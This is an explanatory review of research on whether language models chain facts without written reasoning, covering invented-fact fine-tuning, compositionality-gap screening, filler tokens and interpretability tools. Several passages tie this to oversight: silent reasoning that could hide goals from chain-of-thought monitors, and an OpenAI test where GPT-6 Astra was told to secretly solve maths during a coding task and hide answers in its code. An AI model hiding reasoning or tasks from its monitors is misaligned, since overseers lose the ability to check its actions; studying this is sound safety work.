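To test this, they invented a rule that paired each city with an animal, so that if "John Doe dax Tokyo" was true, "John Doe wug the tiger" followed. The model trained on facts and consequences for 80 people, and then on facts alone for 20 others. It was much better at working out the animals for the 20 new people if the facts about the first 80 had come before their consequences, or been mixed in with them, than if the consequences had come first. It still improved a little when the consequences came first, so the proposed mechanism can't be the only one.

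They also checked whether the mechanism could be moved from one model to another. Let W_F be a model's weights after it has learned the facts, and W_F,C its weights after it has gone on to learn their consequences. The difference between the two should contain the step from city to animal. The researchers added it to the weights W_F′ of a model that had learned different cities for the same people:

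W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,C − W_F).

The average rank of the animals that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from a model that had learned only the consequences gave an average rank of 8.38. The grafted model also ranked the original animals better than chance, at 3.30, so the weight change contained some memorised answers as well as the general step.

This account explains why one real fact makes such a difference. Pretraining has probably given Llama practice at using a famous landmark's location as a second step, but no practice at using Hay's birthplace that way.

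The near-perfect scores on first steps are compatible with the 20% in the mixed experiment, because choosing among 20 languages is easier than producing an answer. A loose association between John Doe and Japan would be enough to put Japanese first. The cities are also among the best known in the world. The 1.80 for second steps is harder to reconcile with the results for Ye and colleagues' small models, which never learned to use a fact as a second step without practice. OLMo's pretraining data presumably included many questions and sentences about unnamed mayors, which may have prepared it for a new one. Feng and colleagues found the same general pattern in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, but these models did worse on second steps.

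The results also depended on the learning rate. At 0.00001, OLMo learned the facts as well as it did at 0.000003 but was clearly worse at using them. Balesni and colleagues used the higher rate to train Llama on two invented facts. The best rate differs between models, so this may not have affected Llama's result, but a lower rate might have given a result slightly above chance.

### From a "curse" to a more careful conclusion

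Balesni and colleagues first published their work in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, without the mixed experiment. In that version, they concluded that language models lack a general ability to chain facts without writing out the steps, and suggested that this might be a basic limitation like the reversal curse. They saw a possible benefit for safety, because a model that can't reason silently would have to plan in text that people can read, making it harder to pursue hidden goals.

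The current version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, makes the narrower claim that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but do so unreliably, and that it is unclear how the ability changes with size. It also warns that testing only real facts can lead researchers to mistake memorised answers for reasoning, while testing only invented facts can lead them to mistake a side effect of fine-tuning for a limit on what models can do.

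Accuracy in the mixed experiment was 20% on questions whose answers no model could have memorised, so models can sometimes chain facts. Shi's 49% result suggests that the remaining failures have more to do with how fine-tuning stores a fact than with the model's ability to use it.

To study monitoring, Balesni and colleagues now recommend replacing two-hop questions with realistic agent tasks, including harmful ones, and measuring whether a second model that reads the agent's written reasoning can catch the harmful ones. That seems right, partly because combining two newly taught facts is an unusual case. An agent planning something harmful would mostly combine details from its prompt with facts it learned in pretraining, and in the experiments so far, models can sometimes do this without writing anything down.

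## Tests on real facts that screen out memorised answers

Commercial models learn most of their facts in pretraining, so the most direct way to test whether they can combine facts is to ask them about real people, places and works. But developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers usually can't check whether a correct answer appeared in that text. Instead, they check that the model can recall each fact separately, then throw out any question it might be able to answer without combining the two.

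### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the check for known facts in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and also asked for each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

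gap = (questions with both facts known and a wrong two-hop answer) / (questions with both facts known).

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of 20 chains, such as the one from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo to Italy. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 40 single questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, a gap of 40%. When the two-hop questions were worded differently, it got 14 right and the gap fell to 30%. The models' typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

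Press and colleagues found that the gap didn't close as GPT-3 models got larger, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) still cites their work as evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem. In newer models, the gap does shrink somewhat with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured a gap of 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights and 39% for one with 405 billion. For OLMo 2, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion weights to 49% at 32 billion. The gains got smaller as the models grew, and the chat-tuned version of the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion-weight model.

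These percentages combine four tasks, and only two need facts about the world: naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The other two are translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts also gave ten solved examples instead of stating the question, so a model could fail because it hadn't worked out what to do. The results are therefore hard to compare with those for GPT-3, which answered ordinary questions.

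The gap can also stay the same while a model gets better at chaining. Suppose a small model can recall both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly. A larger model answers 80 of those correctly, but it can also recall both facts for another 100 questions about more obscure people, and it answers 40 of these correctly. Its gap is still 40%, even though it did better on the first 100 questions.

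A more serious problem is that the gap counts every right answer as a success at combining facts. One of the 20 chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Any model's training data contains many sentences that mention both the Eiffel Tower and Paris, so the model hardly needs the intermediate step, France, to answer "Paris".

### How a model can skip a step

A model could answer the Eiffel Tower question from a memorised pairing if the first entity and the answer appeared together in training. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, searched Wikipedia for such pairs from 3,000 questions that each need two to four facts. For more than two thirds of the questions, the first entity and the answer appeared together, in some cases over 10,000 times. One question asks where the manufacturer of Fanta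 has its headquarters. By their count, "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appear together 25,834 times, so a model could answer without identifying the manufacturer. That count is surprisingly high and may include pages with words like "Fantasy", which a simple text search would also match.

A model doesn't necessarily use every pairing it has read. Ju and colleagues have better evidence of whether it does, from knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympics, and a researcher changes the host to France. Asked which continent will host the next Olympics, a model that gets the continent from the country should now answer "Europe" instead of "Asia". A model that uses a memorised shortcut, a direct link between the next Olympics and Asia, will still answer "Asia". In tests of this kind on GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, two older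 open models, Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures to shortcuts. In those cases, the first entity and the answer tended to appear together more often.

They also compared the neurons that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its single facts. The overlap was smaller when the first entity and the answer often appeared together, as one would expect if the model was skipping steps. But the difference was slight (2.9% against 3.4%), so the editing results are more convincing.

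A model can also be right by guessing a frequent answer. Another of the 3,000 questions asks for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, and the expected answer is Donald Trump. Ju and colleagues found no passage that mentions both men, so removing questions whose subject and answer appear together would leave this one in the test. But a model that knows nothing about Rivers might still name Trump, because he appears so often in text about heads of state.

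Some questions almost contain their answers. In another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model must name the city where a product's maker has its headquarters. For the Toyota Alphard, the answer is "Toyota", because the company is based in a city of the same name. A model that stopped at the bridge entity, the company, would therefore answer correctly without taking the second step.

The remaining shortcut is a description so common that it works as a name. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt gives the example of asking for the day of the month on which the 17th US president was born. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him. The question is then about as easy as asking when Andrew Johnson was born. The model still has to recall his birthday, which it wouldn't need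 to do if it had memorised the pairing. No sharp line separates a description from a name, so researchers have to judge which phrases to leave out.

### Deleting part of the question

One way to catch shortcuts is to remove part of a question and see whether the model still gets the answer. Biran and colleagues did this with 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the prompt for that model. Omitting the song catches guesses at popular people, and omitting "performer" catches a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono. These checks removed between 10% and 14% of the prompts, depending on the model.

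The method takes few resources and needs no access to the training data, and researchers still use it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends the dataset to several languages and includes questions with the first entity missing, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?"

However, a model can pass both checks and still use a shortcut. If its training data included a sentence about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it might recall the answer only when given the whole phrase. The checks also cover only the model's top answer, so they miss an association that ranks Yoko Ono second in both shortened prompts, even though it would make the full question much easier.

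Biran and colleagues' filter can also make the opposite mistake and throw out real chaining. For example, a model might interpret "The spouse of Imagine" as a careless way of asking about the singer's wife, identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono.

Balesni and colleagues applied these filters to 19 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Llama, drawing 1,500 random questions for each. They scored only the questions for which a model knew both facts. They left out reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, because they can't always be stopped from doing so. Many models gave no correct direct answers in most categories of question. When they could write out their steps, most models got some questions right in at least half of the categories.

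### A dataset built to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset to address this problem. Their example prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the games, so the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without combining the two facts, because many pages mention both Johansson and the United States without referring to the Olympics. The United States is also a good guess without knowing her birth year, since it has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country.

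To rule out memorised pairings, Yang and colleagues excluded every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. This is stricter than looking for sentences that state the answer. The Johansson question would be excluded even if no page connected her with the Olympics, because her name and the answer appear together for other reasons.

The SOCRATES dataset, whose name comes from "shortcut-free latent reasoning", uses relations and facts chosen to make good guesses less likely. It also excludes questions that a model might still answer by guessing or by matching only part of the question.

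Their measure, latent composability, is roughly the share of two-hop questions that a model answers directly, counting only questions for which it knows both facts. It equals 100% minus the compositionality gap, so a composability of 80% corresponds to a gap of 20%.

Models could still answer some of the questions, but their success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

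### Why countries and years differ

With a difference this large, a single score for two-hop questions means little unless one knows what the questions are about. If a model scored 80% on countries and 5% on years, its average on a test with nine country questions for every year question would be

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%.

The same model would average 12.5% if the proportions were reversed. *Bridge Routing Heads* has 18,893 chains that pass through a country, because Wikidata records the citizenship of many people and the country of origin of many works. Scores on datasets like this will partly reflect how well models handle chains that pass through countries.

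Neither result fits the simplest version of the layer-order argument, which predicts about 50% whatever the bridge entity is. Models score well above 50% with countries, so they have probably stored facts about countries where the second lookup can use them. They score well below it with years, so something other than an even scattering of facts across layers must be causing failures.

One explanation is that models get more practice at using countries as the starting point for a second step, and Ye and colleagues' small models needed such practice. Writers often refer to a country without naming it, but outside quizzes they rarely use someone's year of birth to identify that year's Olympic host.

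Precision may matter too. Approximate information about where someone comes from is often enough to pick out the right country, but picking out her birth year takes more exact information. A model that has narrowed the year to 1983, 1984 or 1985 has almost found the bridge entity, but each of those years leads to a completely different second fact.

Guessing from names could also explain the 80%. People's names often suggest a country but almost never a year of birth. A model that has read very little about someone called Virtanen could guess Finland from the surname and then recall a fact about Finland. A search for shared pages wouldn't catch this, because the guess works even if the person and the answer never appeared together. The model would still be making a real second step, but it would have inferred the bridge entity instead of recalling it. Requiring the model to know both facts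 doesn't rule this out, because it could also guess from the surname when asked only for the person's country.

Yang and colleagues also found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on question types with higher composability. This supports the view that models identify the country as an intermediate step, although it doesn't show whether they recalled it as a stored fact or inferred it from a name.

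### Direct answers compared with written steps

Models did much better on Yang and colleagues' questions when they could write a chain of thought. This comparison is easier to trust than a score for direct answers, because the questions and the model's knowledge are the same in both conditions. Shortcuts are also available in both, but memorised answers mostly raise the score for direct answers, since a model can give them immediately. This makes the benefit of chain of thought look smaller than it is. An advantage for chain of thought is good evidence that writing out the steps helps, even when the screening is imperfect.

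The improvement from writing out the steps also helps to explain the low score on questions involving years. If the models had failed because the questions were badly worded, or because they had only partly learned the facts, writing out the steps should have helped much less.

In a related test, Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation, allowing the reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

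| Developer | Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

This is weaker evidence about written steps, because each pair of models differs in other ways too. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o4-mini, so Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to say what caused the improvement. A gap remained even for models that could write out the intermediate answer, which is a little surprising. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which left the model to infer the task from examples.

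### What screening can establish

Outside researchers looking for pairs that appear together have to search public text instead of a model's real training data. This works fairly well for common pairs. Ju and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and the counts had a correlation of 0.74.

Searching a sample of training text works much less well for rare pairs, which are the ones that matter once the common pairs are removed. The Dolma sample contained about 10 billion tokens. If two entities appear together once in every trillion tokens, a sample of that size would miss them about 99% of the time, while the training data of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of similar text would contain them together about 15 times. Searching more text reduces this problem, but developers also train on text that isn't public. A search for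 names can also miss pages, such as those that are in another language or call someone only "the actress".

Balesni and colleagues therefore doubt that filtering can settle how much of a model's success comes from memory. They interpret Yang and colleagues' results as showing that most, but not all, of models' success at answering directly comes from memorised answers. Yang and colleagues describe the remaining ability as promising, but only for certain types of question. Both can be true, since a model could rely on memory for most of the two-hop questions people usually ask and still be able to combine two facts linked by a country. Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem of memorised answers but requires fine-tuning.

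Strict screening also tends to leave questions about entities that few people write about. Famous people and places appear alongside almost everything connected with them, so a filter on shared pages removes questions about them first. Even the less strictly filtered dataset that Balesni and colleagues used asks who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. A model might know both facts well enough to answer when asked directly, but not well enough to use one to find the other. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52% on better-known facts, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly.

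A low score after strict screening may therefore underestimate how well a model chains familiar facts. A high score is more informative, because screening removes the easiest ways to get one without chaining. So the 80% score for countries is stronger evidence that models can chain facts than the 5% score for years is evidence that they can't.

The difference between country and year questions is probably more reliable than either number alone, because both kinds of question went through the same screening. Documents missed by the search could explain the 75-point difference only if they revealed the answers to most of the country questions and almost none of the year questions. This is possible, since a page about someone often mentions facts about her country too, but the search would have had to fail very unevenly.

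## How accurately recent models chain and add real facts

In Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the right birth date for 99% of celebrities. But when asked for an immediate yes or no on whether a celebrity was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. Models released since then combine real facts much more often, especially when they can look up both facts at the same time.

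GPT-4 did better at judging which of two celebrities was born first, unless their birth dates were close together. It scored 81.6% across all pairs, 71.1% on people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% on people born between 1900 and 1910. Approximate dates are enough to put Napoleon before Elvis Presley, but not to order two people born a few years apart. So GPT-4 could apparently use approximate dates in a direct answer but not exact ones, even though it could state the exact ones when asked.

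GPT-4 could say straight away whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even, and it could answer the question about a birth month once it had written out the date, so the idea of an even number wasn't the difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on questions of this kind in October 2024, but they give only examples for these models, not scores.

### Questions linked by numbers

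In January 2026, Greenblatt tested newer models on two-hop questions, most of which link two facts through a number. One is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pairing. Numbers also make it easy to join unrelated facts, which is harder when the bridge entity is a person or a country.

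Most questions start with a fact that gives a whole number, such as someone's age at death, the atomic number of an element or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. The next step uses that number to pick out something else, such as the state that was 37th to join the United States or the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer questions then ask for a further fact, such as the state's flower or the winner's birthday. For example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question that starts from Alexander Pushkin's age at death and asks for the flower of the state with that number. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

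Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers, such as 50 states or over 100 elements, that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He applied the same limit to the values in the middle of a chain, because a model that guessed the bridge entity would only have to recall the second fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku is presumably decent at guessing, yet it scored very low on the two-hop questions, which suggests that these precautions worked.

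Missing knowledge can't explain many of the failures either, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, the model checked. It got 99.7% of the separate facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first.

In the main test, Greenblatt marked a reply wrong if the model wrote anything before the answer other than a stock phrase like "the answer is". Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he wrote the start of its reply himself, showed it 20 solved examples, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned in some cases where OpenRouter, the service he used to access it, didn't return the reasoning. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores. That seems reasonable, since Gemini did little better than chance on four-hop questions, which it should have been able to solve by reasoning.

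| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler tokens | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler tokens | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

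It's worth checking whether longer chains fail simply because errors add up. Suppose a model always recalls the first fact and then completes each further step with probability p. Its accuracy on a question with n hops would be

pⁿ⁻¹.

Gemini's 60% on two hops gives p = 0.6, which predicts 36% on three hops and about 22% on four. Its actual three-hop accuracy is close to that, at 34%, but its four-hop accuracy is much lower than predicted. Gemini seems to run out of layers for further lookups, as expected if each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before.

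The templates are fairly narrow. Most of the later steps look up an entry in a numbered list, such as the elements, the states in order of joining or the prize winners by year. People often use these lists by number, so the training data probably contains many examples of this kind of lookup. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro's 60% is so far above the 5% that the best models reached on Yang and colleagues' questions with a year as the bridge entity, although Gemini 3 Pro is also newer.

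Scores also depend on how well known the facts are. Greenblatt tested a set of better-known facts that used only states and elements for the later steps. Opus 4 did better on this set, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set leaves out.

### What filler tokens add

When Greenblatt added filler, a count from 1 to 300, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions nearly doubled, as did Gemini 3 Pro's on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. For the models he could test with different amounts of filler or repetition, accuracy rose smoothly as the amount increased.

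Repeating the question may help because attention only covers earlier text. When a model first processes "What element has atomic number", it hasn't yet reached the mention of Tesla later in the question. Every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question, and so can filler tokens placed after the question.

However, neither method gives the model more layers, so neither can replace a chain of thought. The model can only do the same kind of work at more positions. For example, it can handle two facts at separate positions or try again to recall a fact it missed.

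Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied this in open models, whose hidden states they could inspect. They placed filler (dots, a count or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. On sums like Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The table gives results for three other tasks, without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
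|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the question doesn't state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The three kinds of filler worked about equally well, but scrambled counts and alphabets helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model hadn't seen it yet. With filler, Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

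Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models computed during the filler. This technique passes hidden states from each layer through the model's final output step, as if the model had to produce a token at that layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number appeared at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

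In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. This fits the view that filler widens a single forward pass without turning it into a chain of thought.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on what the filler tokens held. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied what the attention layers had stored at the first question's filler tokens into the second question. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler tokens carried the recalled fact, although the second question was still in the prompt and usually kept the model from switching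 answers completely.

An automated method recovered the intermediate values from these hidden steps 82–94% of the time. It used only the model's hidden states, and another language model interpreted the results. All four tasks break down into clear steps, so values like a person's age are probably easier to find than a vague intention would be.

The choice of filler and prompt can make a large difference to a model's score. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, another open model, using multiplication of four-digit numbers. It reports that the kinds of filler that did the most harm without solved examples worked best with five or ten examples, and vice versa. Multiplication isn't recall, but the result is a reason to treat any score for direct answers as a lower estimate of what a model can do, since a different prompt might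 have raised the score.

### Adding two facts and then using the sum

In Greenblatt's other dataset, each answer is the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right when the prompt repeated the question five times. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler and 86.7% without it. Both models scored much lower on two-hop questions.

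He then added one step by asking for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own. If Opus 4.5 could do it as reliably inside a longer question as it could answer single facts, it would get about

0.857 × 0.997 ≈ 85%

of the questions right. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but this is unlikely to matter much, because accuracy on the sums was similar for different kinds of fact.

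The extra step lowers accuracy so much because the model can recall the two original facts in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. In DeepSeek V3, the sum appeared only in the last layers. If Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro work similarly, most of the layers that store facts about elements have already run by the time the sum is available.

Imprecise sums may add to the problem. To output the right sum, a model only has to make it slightly more likely than its neighbours, but a lookup in the same forward pass has to start from the hidden state, which may contain a blend of several nearby numbers. Gemini's answers to longer sums suggest that it often has only an approximate total. When it had to add six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the right total, which was typically almost 300. Writing the sum down would remove this problem, because the next forward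 pass would start from one definite number.

Adding isn't always easier than chaining, though. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did far worse on sums of two facts than on the letter task, which asked, for example, for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. This is probably partly because a guess is far more likely to be right for a letter than for a sum, since there are only 26 letters and some are much more common at the end of a name. These models may also be worse at arithmetic.

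### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned this into two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions. The easier one was whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) without written steps. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 128 times each, and both were right every time.

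Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got this wrong in all 128 tries. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both bets should be settled in the models' favor. This is clear for the easier question but less clear for the harder one, because the original bet probably wasn't meant to allow solved examples in the prompt. Greenblatt normally needed these to keep Gemini from reasoning, though he found a way to avoid them for this question. It is also easy to recall that a cube has six faces, and Gemini answered only 36% of a wider set of questions of this form correctly. Gao underestimated how soon a model would pass his test, but he was right that this kind of question would still be hard for most models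 at the end of 2025.

### Longer chains from memory and from the prompt

Models also struggle with longer chains that don't run through numbers. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off, and counted only chains where the model could answer a separate question about each fact. The models got 37–64% of two-hop questions right, but no more than 12% of those with four or more hops. If each added hop had multiplied accuracy by 0.64, the best model would have got about 26% of four-hop questions right, so accuracy again fell faster than a constant error rate would predict.

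The two-hop scores may slightly overstate how well models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two non-adjacent entities had a direct link in Wikidata. But two entities can appear together on thousands of web pages without such a link, so models could have answered some of the remaining questions from a memorised pairing.

*Omanic* (2026) found a similar gap with a different set of multi-hop questions. Even when a model answered every separate step correctly, its direct answer to the full question was right only about 60% of the time.

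The models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models were right every time on two hops and at least 94% of the time on three. Their accuracy fell on longer chains. At six hops, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two were at chance.

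Greenblatt found much the same with Opus 4.5. His prompt included a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When he also repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Without the tables, no model he tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

On the longest chains, models did best when they could use both the prompt and their memory. When Detkov and colleagues kept the real names in the prompt, accuracy on six hops was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. A model that misses a step in the prompt may recall it instead. Real names could also help it rule out unlikely answers, so the improvement may not come entirely from better chaining.

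Some two-step questions remain hard even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. About eight points in a network like this are exactly two links from a given point, so a random pick would be right about 14% of the time. The links have no labels to follow, and the model also has to exclude points it can reach in one link. Chains of real facts are easier because each step usually has a single answer.

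### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives much better direct answers than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest comparison on chains of facts uses several versions of one question, each starting at a different point in the chain. The question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a city's international airport is named after. The simplest version names the city, Belgrade, and the others describe it less and less directly.

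| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each model answered each version 20 or 50 times, and OpenAI's system counted no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. Even the Belgrade version takes three steps: city to inventor, the inventor's surname to a number, and that number to an element. The Danube version takes four steps. In January, the models Greenblatt tested did little better than chance on questions of that length.

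Astra was probably following at least part of the chain, because its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% with extra steps at the start. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor without working out the city, but the extra steps shouldn't have made much difference to a guess. These are four versions of one question, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other chains. On a wider set of 24 questions, though, Astra was never less accurate than Sol.

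OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more systematic test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute measured how long people take to solve competition maths problems that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. Maths problems also depend less on recalling facts, so the result shows a general improvement in unwritten reasoning rather than in chaining facts specifically.

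A much deeper network doesn't seem to explain this improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 got less than 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right, so even with twice the depth, Astra would have to use it much more effectively.

Astra may run some of its layers more than once, as the talk of a recurrent architecture suggests. Looping helped Zhang and colleagues' small model with two-hop questions, and it could help a large one even if it hardly changed the total number of steps through the layers. There is no direct evidence that this happens in Astra, and better training could also have taught it to store facts in more useful places.

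Astra still needs written steps for longer problems. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task and hide the answers in its code. Astra could solve them, but a second model that read its reasoning and actions detected the maths every time.

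## What happens inside the model during a two-hop question

When a model correctly names the city where Anya's employer has its headquarters, researchers can examine its hidden states to check whether it first identified the employer, Meta, which is called the bridge entity. They often find the bridge entity there, and changing it often changes the answer. However, the evidence that models identify the bridge entity is stronger than the evidence that they use it, and recent work disputes whether models work through the steps of longer chains in order from layer to layer.

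### Tools for looking inside a model

The logit lens is one way to translate a hidden state into words. It treats the hidden state as if it were the model's output. Brauer and colleagues used it to study filler tokens. If "Lennon" gets a high probability after "the performer of Imagine", the hidden state probably contains information about John Lennon. The method works less well in early layers, because they represent information in a different form from the one the model's final step takes as input.

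Researchers can also use patching, which means copying a hidden state to another layer, position or prompt. If the answer changes, something in that hidden state probably affected it.

Patchscopes is a method that uses patching to read hidden states. Researchers give the model a prompt that lists short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x". They replace the hidden state of "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the text. If the model then describes John Lennon, they conclude that the hidden state encoded him.

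The most detailed method traces which internal features cause an answer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, builds a replacement model in which a large set of features replaces the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many represent a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and draw these contributions as an attribution graph. The replacement model only approximates the real one, so they have to test the graph by changing the features in the real model.

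### Finding the bridge entity and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measured the two steps separately in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Let x be the hidden state there after a given layer. The recall score is

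R(x) = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder"),

where p is the probability from the logit lens. They compared this score with the score for a prompt that points to someone else. One change replaced the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other replaced the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model isn't identifying the singer, the original prompt should have the higher score about half the time.

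For the second step, they compared the model's output with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of next-token probabilities and H is cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets are more alike, then the consistency score is

C = −½H(p₁, p₂) − ½H(p₂, p₁).

They then asked what would happen to C if the model recalled Stevie Wonder slightly more strongly. To do this, they moved the hidden state a small distance α in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

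x̂ = x + α∇R(x).

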